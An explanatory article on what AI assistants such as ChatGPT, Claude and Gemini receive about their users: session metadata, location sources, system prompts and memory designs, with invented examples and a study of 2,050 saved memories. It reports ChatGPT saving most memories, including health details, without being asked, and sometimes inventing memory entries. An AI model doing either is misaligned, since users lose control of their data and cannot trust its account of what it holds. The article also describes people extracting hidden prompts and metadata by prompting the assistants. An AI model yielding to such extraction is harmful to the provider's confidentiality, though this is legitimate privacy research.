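# What AI assistants are told about their users: location, account data, memory and privacy expectations

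## What the model receives besides the user's message

An AI assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, uses a large language model to answer requests. Before the model receives a user's message, the company that runs the assistant usually adds other material, such as the date, the user's approximate location, instructions about tone and safety, notes from earlier conversations, and sometimes emails from an account the user has linked. Users rarely see this material, although some of it is about them. It largely determines how much the assistant appears to know about the user.

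### How a reply comes out of a context window

A language model writes a reply one token at a time, each time computing what is likely to come next from the text so far. A token is about three quarters of an English word. The context window is all the text the model can read when it writes a given reply. Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* compares it to a working memory and distinguishes it from the much larger body of text used to train the model.

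A model is a stateless function, meaning that it processes the text it receives and keeps none of it for the next reply, as the software developer Simon Willison explains in *Training is not the same as chatting* (2024). So when a user sends the tenth message of a conversation, the app sends the first nine again, along with the replies. Loomba and Leong (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, an article for the law firm ZwillGen, compare this to handing the model its notes again and again.

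The context window of current flagship Claude models holds up to a million tokens, about three copies of *Moby-Dick*, according to Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*. When a conversation nears the limit, the app has the model summarize it and replaces the full text with the summary, so details can be lost.

A fact about a user could be in any of three kinds of memory that people often confuse, which the psychologist Zhicheng Lin distinguishes in *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026). Parametric memory is what training stored in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that define it, which stay fixed during ordinary use. Contextual memory is the text currently in the context window. External memory is everything the product keeps outside the model, such as logs, profiles and documents. It affects a reply only after software copies some of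 it into the window.

A model can have three kinds of information about the person it is answering: what the window contains, what a tool returns (which the software then adds to the window), and what the model infers from either. The weights may also hold facts about a well-known person, but the model can connect those facts to a user only if something in the window identifies that user. Providers may also train later models on conversations. OpenAI may do so with personal accounts when the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on, according to its *Memory in ChatGPT*. Recalling last week's conversation is much simpler than training, because the software only has to find a note and add it to the window.

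### The routes by which user data enter

Anthropic tells developers that the user's prompt is only a small part of the context (*The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models*, 2026). Injected context is anything about the user or the session that the service adds and the user did not type into the conversation. Services add it in several ways.

The system prompt is text that the provider or app developer places before the conversation, where users normally can't see it. Most of it is the same for everyone. The prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, dated April 2026 in Anthropic's *System Prompts*, has several pages on formatting, refusals, user wellbeing and Anthropic's products. Its only visible placeholder for session data is for the current date and time, which the app fills in. The published text is only part of what the model receives. Anthropic now describes it as one version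 of the core prompt, used in some chats with web search off. *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026) points out that it also omits the descriptions of the model's tools. Willison asked Claude for these and got a list of 23 tools, including searches of past conversations, places and the weather.

Session metadata are facts about the current visit. Duck.ai, the search company DuckDuckGo's service for using other companies' models, sends few of them. According to DuckDuckGo's *What information does Duck.ai share with model providers?*, most requests include today's date, the user's time zone and a preferred system of units. They include the user's city only if the user has turned on a setting for it. Other providers pass on different and often longer lists.

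Custom instructions are standing guidance that users write about themselves or how they want answers. In 2023, soon after OpenAI introduced them, a developer known as swyx got ChatGPT to reveal how it received them, and Willison reproduced the wording in *Prompt injected OpenAI's new Custom Instructions to see how it is implemented*. According to the text, the model would see the user's profile in every conversation, the profile was therefore irrelevant to 99% of requests, and the model should "quietly think about" whether the present request was related to it. The wording is old, but it shows that the software loads the information every time and leaves the model to decide whether to use it.

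Memory brings in material from earlier conversations. A saved memory is a stored note about the user, while a memory summary is a longer description that the service writes and keeps up to date. In an example from Anthropic, a user states a preference on Tuesday and Claude writes it down. When the user opens a new conversation on Thursday, the software inserts the note before the first message. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), a substantial group of participants believed that memory lasted only as long as one chat window, and some opened new chats to reset the assistant. A new chat clears the earlier messages from the window, but the software can still insert saved notes.

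Tools let the model fetch data while it is answering. The model writes a request in a set format, and the software carries it out and adds the result to the text in the window before the model continues. A tool may search the web, look up a location, or read a connected app, which is an outside account, such as email, that the user has given the assistant access to. The April 2026 prompt for Claude instructs the model to try a relevant tool, such as looking up the person's location or checking a calendar, before asking the user for missing details. It also instructs the model to search for further tools before saying it has no access to the user's location, memory or files. An auditor who copies out the window at the start of a conversation will therefore miss any tool results added later.

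Providers give mostly practical reasons for supplying this information. A model's training stops at some date (Claude Opus 4.7's reliable knowledge ends in January 2026), so it cannot tell what day it is unless the context window contains the date. DuckDuckGo wants answers to use the right units and the local time. A request for something "near me" cannot be answered without a location. In an example from OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, the service estimates from an IP address that the user is around San Francisco, and ChatGPT turns a question about nearby restaurants into the search query "top restaurants San Francisco". If it also has a memory that the user is vegan, it may search for vegan restaurants instead. OpenAI's main stated reason for memory is that it spares people from repeating themselves. There is also a commercial motive. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) point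 out in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* that OpenAI has introduced advertisements personalised to the conversation.

### Five stages between a fact and a reply

A user who complains that "the assistant has my location" may mean any of several things, and the remedy differs for each. It helps to separate five stages:

1. Collection: the service receives the data.
2. Storage: the service keeps the data for later.
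3. Loading: software places the data in the context window.
4. Inference: the model draws a conclusion about the user that the user did not state.
5. Showing: the reply makes the data or the conclusion visible, outright or by implication.

Data can stop at any of these stages, and can skip some of them. DuckDuckGo collects the user's internet address on every visit to Duck.ai, uses it to guess a region, then removes the address and passes only the guessed region to the model. For users who have turned on the city setting, DuckDuckGo sends the city to the model, then discards it without storing it.

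The opposite case, in which information is stored but not given to the model, is common. Claude's "Pause memory" option keeps existing memories but stops Claude from using them or making new ones, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*. ChatGPT's temporary chats create no memories, but OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes, according to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*. Turning off ChatGPT's use of saved memories doesn't delete them (OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?*). Similarly, ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option reduces future references to a piece of information but doesn't remove its original source.

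Loading and inference are harder to tell apart because the user sees neither. Monteiro and colleagues illustrate the difference with Alice, who asks an assistant to help her email her manager to request sick leave. A memory system might extract the fact that she asked for this help. A model can also infer her role at work, how she gets on with her manager, and something about her health, none of which she stated. The paper describes this as two hops, from the message to a fact and from the fact to a conclusion. Deleting the fact from the list of memories would not prevent a model from reaching the same conclusion while the email is still in the context window.

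An assistant can also infer things about a user without showing it in the reply, but showing an inference can lead to more personal information being collected. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) describes experiments in which one language model played users and another served as an assistant with a memory of past sessions. When the assistant consulted its memory during the conversation, its replies improved, but the record of the sessions also revealed more about the users. The proposed explanation is a loop in which a reply reflects something the assistant has inferred, the user confirms or corrects it, and the answer goes into the record. A short instruction not to state or presuppose personal attributes reduced this leakage to about the level of an assistant with no memory, with little loss of quality. Removing identifying details from the memory or from the users' messages did not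 have this effect. Simulated users may be readier to confirm a guess than real ones, so the size of the effect among people is uncertain.

### A worked example: Maya and the restaurant

Maya is an invented user, and the restaurant and every line of her context are invented too. In March she asked her assistant about folic acid, a B vitamin. In May, a little after three in the morning where she is, she opens a new conversation and asks for a restaurant near her. By the time the model writes its answer, the window contains the following, much shortened:

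```
1  System prompt        Be friendly. Use the places tool for local requests.
2  Session metadata     14 May, 03:07 local time
3  Session metadata     Approximate location: Dublin (from internet address)
4  Custom instructions  Don't give me lists, just pick one.
5  Saved memory         March: asked about folic acid, how much and when to start
6  Maya's message       Can you find me a restaurant near me?
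7  Tool result          The Lantern, central Dublin. Noodles, sushi. Open to 04:00
```

The assistant recommends the Lantern, in the centre of Dublin, and mentions that it is open until four. It adds that she should avoid the raw fish.

| Part of the reply | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| A single restaurant | Line 4 |
| The Lantern, central Dublin | Line 7, from a search that combined her request in line 6 with the city in line 3 |
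| Open until four | Line 7, which matters because of the time in line 2 |
| Avoid the raw fish | Line 5 and the word "sushi" in line 7, joined by an inference |

The right-hand column can be exact because the example is invented, but for a real product it would be partly guesswork. In its course for Claude users, Anthropic asks learners to match parts of a reply to the context behind them, and says only that they will be able to "make some guesses". ChatGPT may list sources under a personalised answer, but OpenAI warns that the list may not show every factor.

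The last row of the table needs explaining because no line states that Maya is pregnant or hopes to be. The model's weights supply the general knowledge that many people take folic acid before and during pregnancy, and that pregnant women often hear advice against raw fish. Line 5 makes the first fact relevant, and line 7 the second. The reply doesn't mention pregnancy either, but the warning implies it. This is a surfaced inference, meaning a conclusion about the user that becomes visible in the reply.

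The folic acid question went through all five stages, with two months between storage and loading. Her location took a shorter path. The service collected an internet address in May, estimated a city from it and loaded the city, which then showed in the reply. The window doesn't show whether the service also stored the address. The reply uses the hour only to pick somewhere still open. A model could draw other conclusions about a person who wants a meal at three in the morning, and Maya can't tell from the reply whether this one did.

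## Listing session data: location, time, device and account

Maya's invented context window had two lines about her session, giving the local time and a city, but a real one can hold many more. In *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, Willison (2025) reproduced a block headed "User Interaction Metadata" that ChatGPT printed for him that May. Its twelve entries are the fullest published example of what a consumer assistant receives about a session.

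### Twelve entries from ChatGPT, May 2025

Willison got the block by asking ChatGPT to copy out in full the text under four headings. This worked only on a paid plan with the "Reference chat history" setting turned on.

| Entry | Content in Willison's block |
|---|---|
| Country | United States, with a warning that a VPN could make this wrong |
| App | ChatGPT's own app on an iOS device |
| Conversation depth | 2.5 on average |
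| Name | Simon Willison, from the account; no preferred name |
| Models used | o4-mini-high in 63% of past conversations, o3 in 19%, others in the rest |
| Active days | 2 in the last 1 day, 8 in the last 7, 11 in the last 30 |
| Local hour | 6 |
| Account age | 237 weeks |
| User agent | App version, iOS 18.5, phone model code "iPhone17,2" |
| Message length | 3,957 on average |
| Topics and quality | Of the last 121 messages, 40% "other_specific_info", 29% making images, 13% creative ideas; 25% "good interaction quality", 7% bad |
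| Plan | ChatGPT Plus |

A VPN sends a user's traffic through another computer, so websites detect that computer's location. A user agent is a line of text that identifies an app or browser to a server.

This text comes from ChatGPT's output, not from an OpenAI publication. The security researcher Johann Rehberger also extracted the same section heading, so ChatGPT is unlikely to have made the section up. But his post *How ChatGPT Remembers You* (Embrace The Red, 2025) also reports that ChatGPT sometimes invented entries in its list of saved memories, using material from later sections. Willison could check his name, phone and plan, but nobody outside OpenAI can check the topic counts or the quality ratings.

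Several of the entries suggest further details about the user. The account was 237 weeks old in May 2025, so it dates from about November 2020, two years before ChatGPT existed. Its owner was probably using OpenAI's earlier products for developers. "iPhone17,2" is Apple's code for the iPhone 16 Pro Max, then its most expensive phone. If the average message length is in characters, it equals about 650 words, which suggests that the user pastes in code or documents.

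The figure of two active days out of one makes sense if it counts calendar dates, since any 24 hours usually touch two dates and any seven days touch eight. On that reading, Willison had used ChatGPT every day for a week and on only three other dates that month. A model could conclude that something in his life had recently changed, perhaps a new project or time off work.

Unlike the rest of the data, the quality ratings are judgments. Some system had evidently graded his messages or the exchanges around them and given the model the totals. These probably wouldn't help with a request for a recipe, but they could lead a model to treat someone as a difficult customer.

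### What is known of these fields in 2026

OpenAI has changed ChatGPT many times since then. Several of its 2026 documents are relevant, but none lists what the model receives about a session.

OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) lists the data the company collects, including most of what would be needed to produce Willison's block: country, time zone, dates and times of access, user agent, device type and the features a person uses. It also lists data that the block didn't contain, such as date of birth, payment information, the name of the device and, on the Free and Go plans, which kinds of advertisement the person looks at. OpenAI can store a date of birth without ever passing it to the model, so the policy only shows the most that OpenAI could load.

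ChatGPT probably still receives the user's local hour in some form. OpenAI announced in its *ChatGPT release notes* (August 2026) that ChatGPT had "a better sense of your local time during a conversation".

OpenAI's *Reference*, written for developers whose apps connect to ChatGPT, has the most exact list of fields. When ChatGPT calls one of these apps, it can attach the user's language setting, a user agent, a coarse location, and anonymised identifiers for the user, the conversation and the organisation. The coarse location can contain a city, region, country, time zone, latitude and longitude. OpenAI warns developers that the location and user agent may be missing. In a post on OpenAI's developer forum titled *_meta field now missing from tools/call POST request from openai*, a developer complained that the whole set had stopped arriving. The developer masked the real coordinates in the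 post's sample, so their nine decimal places are not evidence of accuracy.

These fields go to the app's server, and OpenAI doesn't describe them as input to the model, but they can still reach the model indirectly. In OpenAI's sample code, a café-finding app reads the user's city from the attached location and returns text such as "Cafes in San Francisco", which the model then reads.

Developers who build an assistant on a provider's model can miss a field if they list only what their own code sends, because the provider may add others. In August 2025, Willison (2025) gave GPT-5 his own system prompt through OpenAI's API and asked for the date. The model answered correctly because OpenAI had added a hidden prompt that began with the date.

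### How a service obtains a location

Willison's block listed only a country, but his ChatGPT could also identify his town. A service can get a user's location in several ways, and turning one off doesn't disable the others.

**Internet address.** Every device needs an internet (IP) address to receive a reply, and databases match ranges of addresses to countries, states or cities. The match can be wrong if the user has a VPN or an employer's network that connects to the internet somewhere else. ChatGPT may use this estimate by default. When OpenAI launched its search feature in 2024, Willison (2024) typed only "weather" and got the forecast for Half Moon Bay, California, without granting location permission. He noticed that even if the model has no location at the start, it can read the town in the search results and use it for the rest of the conversation.

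At about the same time, Dominik Peters asked ChatGPT for the metadata in its system message. The answer gave the time to the second, his time zone, the French town of Nanterre and an IP address. Willison could not determine how the IP address got there. OpenAI now says it does not pass IP addresses to outside search companies, but this does not establish whether the model ever receives one.

**Device permission.** A phone can work out its position from satellites and nearby networks, often to within a few metres. An app or website needs the user's permission to read that position.

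**Time zone.** A browser gives any web page the device's time zone without asking the user, and a VPN does not change it. How much this reveals depends on the format. "UTC+1" covers dozens of countries, while the standard named zones are narrower. For example, Europe/Dublin means Ireland, and Pike County in Indiana has its own zone.

**Account details.** Google may take a general area from the home or work address saved in a user's account.

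**Earlier conversations.** Stored memories can supply a location even when no sensor or address lookup has. Willison once asked ChatGPT to dress his dog in a pelican costume, and the picture included a large Half Moon Bay sign. ChatGPT explained that he had mentioned the town before. His memory summary also included the town, with references to conversations about local elections, restaurants and pelicans. He also had to repeat an experiment in which ChatGPT guessed where a photo was taken, because ChatGPT could have got the answer from old chats.

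Refusing the device's location permission is therefore only a first step for someone who doesn't want an assistant to know their town. Accurate labelling is also harder for designers, because a city in a reply could have come from any of these sources.

### ChatGPT's device location sharing

OpenAI began letting consumer users share their device's location with ChatGPT on 26 March 2026. Sharing is off by default. Turning it on also turns on precise location, which can be as exact as a street address. On iOS and Android, users can then turn off precise location and keep sharing an approximate one. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Search* doesn't mention this option for other platforms. ChatGPT may suggest turning on location sharing when it would help answer a question. Parents who have set up parental controls can turn off location sharing for a teenager.

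OpenAI says that it deletes the precise location after using it for a reply, but the reply itself stays in the chat history until the user deletes the conversation. This includes the names of any nearby restaurants and any maps, with the user's exact position removed. The trade publication PPC Land (2026) points out that deletion covers the coordinates but not the text that ChatGPT wrote from them, and that a series of local questions can form a pattern for ChatGPT's memory to draw on. Even without the coordinates, a list of the three nearest pharmacies can place a person within a few streets, and someone who asks from home every week adds the same approximate location to the record each time.

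In what appears to be a newer version of the help page, OpenAI makes a narrower promise: it does not separately store the precise location "outside of what information is included in your ChatGPT conversation and context". It does not define "context". The exception may cover only place names in replies, or coordinates that the software loads for the model to read. Those are very different amounts of information to keep, so a careful auditor would ask OpenAI which it means.

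OpenAI may also share the location with companies that supply business listings or weather reports. It says it takes steps to minimise what it sends them.

### What other services pass to their models

Duck.ai shows that a general-purpose assistant needs little session data. By default, DuckDuckGo passes on only the date, time zone and units, without the account name, device, plan, activity counts or ratings in Willison's block. Requests to two models hosted by a company called Tinfoil also run inside a sealed part of the hardware, so Tinfoil cannot see them. Even this limited data can reveal a user's country, since someone with a US time zone and a preference for miles is almost certainly in the United States.

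Claude's published prompt has a date-and-time placeholder, currentDateTime, in a passage about the model's knowledge. Anthropic instructs Claude to answer as a well-informed person from January 2026 would when talking to someone from the date in that field. The text doesn't show whose time zone the placeholder uses.

Claude receives location separately. Anthropic's *Does Claude use my location?* explains that Claude may use the IP address to find the user's city or region for features such as web search. Users can turn this off in their privacy settings, but Anthropic still infers a country or region for security and to enforce its terms. In late 2025 the company told business customers that it did not collect precise location from GPS, Wi-Fi or Bluetooth (Anthropic's *Does Claude use my team members’ location?*). The April 2026 prompt doesn't specify how precise the results from Claude's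 location tool are.

Some copies of Claude's prompt have contained more than the published text. Anand's *Here are the common elements across system prompts from major LLM chatbots* quotes a line from 2025, "User location: NL", where NL is the country code for the Netherlands. ChatGPT generated the comparison of prompts that includes this line, so it is weak evidence, but the line would fit Anthropic's account of how it uses IP addresses.

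Google's nearest equivalent is a description of data handling, the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). It states that Gemini always collects some location data, by default a general area, and with permission also uses the device's precise location. Gemini may receive a precise location from another Google service, such as Google Maps, even when the user has turned precise location off in the Google app. Google's general location policy states that its search services may also tailor AI responses to an area where the person has searched before.

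Before storing a location in a user's Gemini activity, Google enlarges it to an area of more than three square kilometres with at least 1,000 users, so that the area alone cannot identify anyone. Combining the area with other fields can undo some of this protection. If human reviewers have read a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years. The chat is separated from the account but kept with related data such as language, device type and location. Suppose that one in 20 of the 1,000 people in an area has a certain phone, and one in 50 has the app set to Polish. If phone and language are unrelated, we should expect only one person to match both (1,000 ÷ 20 ÷ 50 = 1).

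xAI, the company behind the Grok assistant, began publishing Grok's system prompts in 2025 after an unauthorised change had produced a run of unprompted political replies. The news report *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* named xAI and Anthropic as two of the only major AI companies it had checked that made their prompts public. Publication doesn't guarantee a complete record. That July, xAI blamed another incident on a sentence in Grok's prompt, and Willison could not find the sentence in the published history, which xAI was updating by hand. A published prompt is also a template. It may show where a user's data would go, but the data themselves exist only in the finished context window.

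### How fields combine: a message at three in the morning

A single field is often harmless, but problems arise when several are combined. The local hour, for example, can suggest that a user works nights or has insomnia, and insomnia is health information.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 users, 50 work nights and write to the assistant at 3 a.m. on 40% of nights. Another 100 have insomnia and do so on 15% of nights. The remaining 850 do so on 1% of nights, perhaps after a party or while caring for a sick child.

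| Who writes at 3 a.m. | On one given night | On both of two given nights |
|---|---|---|
| Night workers | 20 people (46%) | 8 people (77%) |
| People with insomnia | 15 people (34%) | 2.3 people (22%) |
| Everyone else | 8.5 people (20%) | 0.1 people (1%) |

After one night, "works nights" is the best guess but is probably wrong. After two nights, almost everyone with only an occasional reason to be awake is ruled out, assuming that one night has no bearing on the other. The user then almost certainly either works nights or sleeps badly, but it's still unclear which. The device might help to decide, since a phone app suggests someone in bed and an office computer suggests someone at work.

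Willison's block did not contain enough for this calculation because it gave the current hour and the number of active days, but not the hours at which he had been active. A model given "local hour 3" and "active on 30 of the last 30 days" may conclude that the user is awake every night, although the person could have used the assistant at noon on all the other days. The hour may also be wrong if the service estimates it from the IP address of someone using a VPN. OpenAI's logs include times of access and could support a much better inference than the summary the model received, so a short summary can make a model's guesses less accurate but no less intrusive.

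### An inventory of session fields

Providers have stated a purpose for the date, time zone, units, location, language and user agent. The other purposes in this table are the most likely ones, and the last two columns are inferences from what each field contains.

| Field | Source | Purpose | Possible inference | Less revealing substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise location | Device, with permission | Finding the nearest shop or café | Home, workplace, a visit to a clinic or place of worship | A neighbourhood typed in for one question |
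| City or region | Estimate from IP address | Weather, news, local results | Home town, travel | Time zone, with the city requested only when needed |
| Country | Estimate from IP address | Available features, relevant rules | Migration, when combined with language | System of units |
| Time zone | Device setting | Correct dates and times | Country, sometimes a single county | Offset from universal time, such as UTC+1 |
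| Date | Service's clock | Recognising that the model's knowledge may be old | Almost nothing alone | None needed |
| Local hour | Clock and time zone | Finding places that are open | Night work, insomnia, a new baby | "Day" or "night", and only for requests that depend on it |
| Language setting | Device or app | Language and number formats | National origin | The language of the user's message |
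| Device and user agent | Sent automatically by the app or browser | Formatting, technical help | Income, whether the person is at work | "Phone" or "computer" |
| Account name | Registration | Addressing the user | Gender, ethnicity, identity | A nickname that the user chooses |
| Account age and plan | Account and billing records | Explaining features and limits | Technical experience, spending power | A list of the features available |
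| Active days | Usage logs | Unclear | Change of routine, heavy reliance on the assistant | Leave out of the context window |
| Message length and conversation depth | Calculated from past chats | Matching the user's style | Occupation, habits of work | A setting for short or long replies |
| Models used | Usage logs | Judging the user's experience | Technical skill, kind of work | The model now in use |
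| Topic shares | Automatic sorting of past messages | Personalising answers | Interests, occupation | The current message |
| Interaction quality | Automatic rating, by an unknown method | Probably measuring the product | Satisfaction, temper | Keep in company statistics, away from the model |

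## Tracing how memory and connected apps build a profile

Only the last of the four sections that Willison got ChatGPT to print contained session data. The other three came entirely from his earlier conversations and described how he likes his answers, what he talks about, and what ChatGPT had concluded about him.

An assistant can build a profile of a user in three ways. The model can write notes during a conversation, a separate process can reread old conversations and rewrite a description of the user, or the model can search the old material when the user asks a new question. Many products now combine these designs, but they differ in who or what chooses the information to record, when the record reaches the model, and how much of it the user can see.

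### Three designs for memory

Maya, the invented user from the restaurant example, asked about folic acid in March and about restaurants in May. The assistant's design determines whether and how the first question affects its answer to the second.

If the assistant keeps notes, the model that answers a user's question in March also selects it as worth saving and writes a line about it. In May, the software loads that line along with the other notes about her. The model based the line on one conversation and had no information about what she would ask later.

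With a background summary, the answering model may write nothing in March. A separate process later reads the conversation along with many others. It might leave out the folic acid, or it might connect it with a question about maternity leave and write that Maya is probably planning a pregnancy. In that case, the inference happens before storage, and the model that recommends a restaurant in May reads it as an established fact.

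With search, the service writes no separate memory in March because the model can search the old conversation later. In May, the model may search her past chats for "restaurants" and miss the mention of folic acid, but a search for "diet" may find it.

| | Notes during the chat | Summary rewritten in the background | Search when a question arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what to write | The answering model, or the user by asking | A process that reads many chats | Nobody; the original chats, emails or photos serve as the memory |
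| When it reaches the model | Usually at the start of a new chat | Usually at the start of a new chat | Only after the model runs a search |
| What the user can see | A list of notes, often with a notice when the model adds one | Whatever view of the summary the provider offers | The original items, and sometimes the search itself |
| Examples | ChatGPT's saved memories, Claude's topic files | ChatGPT's "dreaming" | Claude's chat search, Gemini's Personal Intelligence |

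### ChatGPT's saved memories

OpenAI began testing memory with a small group of users in February 2024. *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) explained that users could ask ChatGPT to remember something or let it pick up details itself. In one example, a parent mentions a toddler who loves jellyfish, and ChatGPT later suggests a jellyfish in a party hat for the child's birthday card. That September, OpenAI extended the feature to free accounts and added a notice that appears whenever ChatGPT updates its memories.

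ChatGPT saves a memory by calling a tool named "bio". While replying, the model can send this tool a sentence about the user, and the software stores the sentence and returns a confirmation. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which someone types "I prefer work life balance" and ChatGPT saves "User prefers work-life balance" without being asked to.

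When OpenAI replaced this design, it described two weaknesses. The model often saved nothing unless the user gave a strong cue, such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". The notes also became outdated. A note about a July trip was still there in August because no process went back to check it.

### What 2,050 saved memories contained

Dash and colleagues examined what ChatGPT had saved about real users. Only OpenAI has this data for all its users, but the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to a copy of their own. The researchers used Prolific, a website for paid research participants, to recruit people with at least 100 ChatGPT conversations and 90 days of active use. Participants got a copy of their data from OpenAI and donated it to the researchers.

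The researchers searched these files for the bio tool's confirmation message, then worked backwards to the sentence the model had saved and the user's message before it. They found 2,050 memories from 65 of the 80 users. In the conversations that produced any memories, about one in eleven user messages led to a memory.

| What the researchers found | Share of memories | Share of users |
|---|---|---|
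| No detected request to remember | 96% | Not given |
| Personal data | 28% | 91% |
| Special category data, such as health or religion | 7% | 54% |
| Health data | About 4% | 35% |
| Psychological content | 52% | 97% |

The percentages of users must refer to the 65 people with memories, since 91% of 80 would be 73 people, more than the number who had any. On that basis, about 23 people had health information in their saved memories.

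To get the 96% figure, the researchers searched users' messages for phrases such as "remember", "note that" and "add to memory", and found that only 84 memories followed one. The search may have missed some requests, because the phrases listed in the paper are all English and 30 of the 65 users wrote mainly in other languages. But even if it missed two requests for every one it found, ChatGPT would still have created 88% of the memories without being asked.

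The memories were not secret, because ChatGPT had been showing a notice of new ones since 2024 and users could open the list and read it. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT May Be Building Psychological Profiles of Everyday Users Behind the Scenes* (2026) reproduces a social media post from October claiming that ChatGPT was "secretly writing a psychological profile of every user". The study measured who started the process, not whether users noticed.

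GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, did most of the sorting behind the 28% figure. Two researchers also sorted 100 of the memories by hand, and the model agreed with them 74% of the time on average, so these figures are rough. The model's instructions were also narrower than the law. They listed names, addresses and aspects of a person's economic, cultural or social identity as examples of personal data, and a language preference as an example of something that is not. The GDPR covers any information relating to an identifiable person, which would include almost every note in a named account. The 28% is better understood as the share of memories with identifying details or facts about someone's place in society.

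Few of the memories concerned health, but many of the 65 users had at least one that did. Users had 32 memories each on average, and one line about arthritis is enough to put a person in the health group. OpenAI had said that it trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive details unless the user asked. The paper doesn't report how many of the sensitive memories followed a request, but its totals give a minimum for those that didn't. About 144 of the 2,050 memories (7%) contained special category data. Even if all 84 detected requests had concerned sensitive matters, about 60 of those memories would have been saved without a detected request.

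The count may also be too low, because people often reveal a condition without naming it. In *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States and found that they tended to state a need instead of a diagnosis, for example by asking for wheelchair-accessible date ideas. A saved note about that request reveals a disability, but a program that sorts notes by their wording could easily file it under leisure.

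The 52% of memories with "psychological content" cover more than the term suggests. The researchers used categories from research on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think and feel. Nearly three quarters of the psychological memories contained a desire, a category that includes ordinary preferences and goals. Emotions appeared in 14% of them, or about 7% of all memories. One memory recorded that a user felt lonely at times despite having friends and family, and another that a user hadn't known what a Gantt chart was.

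Most of the notes accurately reflected what users had written. GPT-4o classified 77% as restating or paraphrasing the user's words and another 14% as following logically from them. It classified the remaining 9% as weakly supported or unsupported, though some of these may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o did not have access to. In one weakly supported note, ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana" after the user asked for bands like Nirvana. This is probably true and does no harm. Inferring a fact about the user from a question is riskier when someone asks about a friend's illness.

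The study included only 80 users. Of these, 58 were men, nearly all lived in the United States or Europe, and all used ChatGPT heavily. The files record each memory when ChatGPT wrote it, so users may have deleted some since. Most importantly, the study covers only the bio tool, not the background summaries that ChatGPT added in 2025 and has relied on since June 2026.

In one of the paper's experiments, the researchers trained and prompted other models to imitate ChatGPT's note-writing, then applied them to messages whether or not ChatGPT had saved notes from them. The share of notes with personal data rose from 28% to between 32% and 35%, and the share with psychological content rose from 52% to between 55% and 59%. These increases are modest, but a system that draws on every message has many times more material. The imitation was imperfect, so the exact percentages matter less than the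 direction of the change.

The researchers also built a tool that rewords messages to reveal less about the sender. For example, it changes "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" to "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" In a test on about 36 messages, two of the researchers judged that nearly all the reworded versions revealed less, and that around nine in ten still got an equally useful answer. Users can also reword messages by hand. Rewording probably works better against single notes than against a background summary, since ten impersonal questions about quitting cannabis still suggest something about the person asking.

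### The chat-history summary of April 2025

On 10 April 2025 OpenAI began letting ChatGPT draw on all of a subscriber's past conversations, in addition to saved memories. Free users got a version limited to short-term continuity in June.

Johann Rehberger's investigation suggested that ChatGPT keeps a detailed summary of past conversations, updates it often, and inserts it at the start of every new chat. The model therefore receives details about a user's hobbies even when the question is about a tax form. Willison had first guessed that ChatGPT searched his old chats when information from them was needed.

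The first section of Willison's summary, "Assistant Response Preferences", recorded that he sometimes asks for theatrical characters, such as a walrus with a Russian accent, but still expects practical content. It also recorded that he "frequently cross-validates information", which describes his character more than his preferences.

"Notable Past Conversation Topic Highlights" contained long paragraphs on his interests between June 2024 and April 2025. They covered programming languages, database performance and the environmental impact of AI, including his attempt to compare that impact with that of sending an orchestra on tour. "Helpful User Insights" listed facts about him, such as the town he lives in, his fondness for pelicans and his experiments with prickly pear syrup, with the evidence for each. Several of these facts were based on conversations that ended in October 2024, seven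 months before he read the list.

*Claude Memory* (Willison, 2025), a post about work by the developer Shlok Khemani, describes another section of the summary, "Recent Conversation Content". It is a dated list of the latest chats, with their topics and some of the user's messages but not the assistant's replies. Willison found this omission reassuring, because he often opens a new chat to escape a model's mistakes and had worried that the summary would bring them back.

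He still objected to the design, mainly because it gave him too little control. The summary added text to every conversation without his permission, and he could not tell how it changed the answers. He could browse the saved memories and delete the ones he didn't want, but he had to know a particular prompt to read the summary. He did think the selection was sensible, and his sillier requests had not taken over the profile.

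### Dreaming, June 2026

OpenAI calls this background process "dreaming". According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the first version was the April 2025 summary, which worked only as a supplement to saved memories. On 4 June 2026 the company began replacing both with a version that works by itself.

The new process reads many conversations and combines them into one set of memories. It records facts that users mention in passing, even if they don't ask it to. It also updates the memories over time, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026". The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes the result as a profile in continuous prose, split into categories such as work, hobbies and travel. Users can still switch back to the older list of separate memories where OpenAI offers the option.

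OpenAI tested the three generations of memory on recalling facts, following preferences, and staying current. According to scores reported by The Decoder, recall of facts rose from 41.5% with the 2024 system to 67.9% in 2025 and 82.8% in 2026. The score for following preferences rose from 31.4% to 71.3%, and the score for staying current rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1% in 2026.

The improvement is large, but the new system still failed about one in six of the recall tests and one in four of the tests that depended on the passage of time. The recall test rewards a model for using a relevant fact correctly. The second test may reward some restraint, because OpenAI's list of preferences includes instructions such as "don't bring up Stan again". But none of the three tests measures whether ChatGPT should have kept the information at all.

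OpenAI's demonstrations show how detailed a profile can become. When a user asks for help planning a few free days in Singapore, ChatGPT recommends restaurants with "real tables" because the user dislikes cramped solo seating, and treats air conditioning as essential when choosing a hotel. In another example, a user asks only for take-out that is still open tonight. The answer starts from Portola Valley and Ladera, two small neighbouring California communities, because ChatGPT's memory includes the user's home area. OpenAI presents this as a success, since an outdated memory would have placed the user in Singapore. The location is also more specific than an IP address would usually give.

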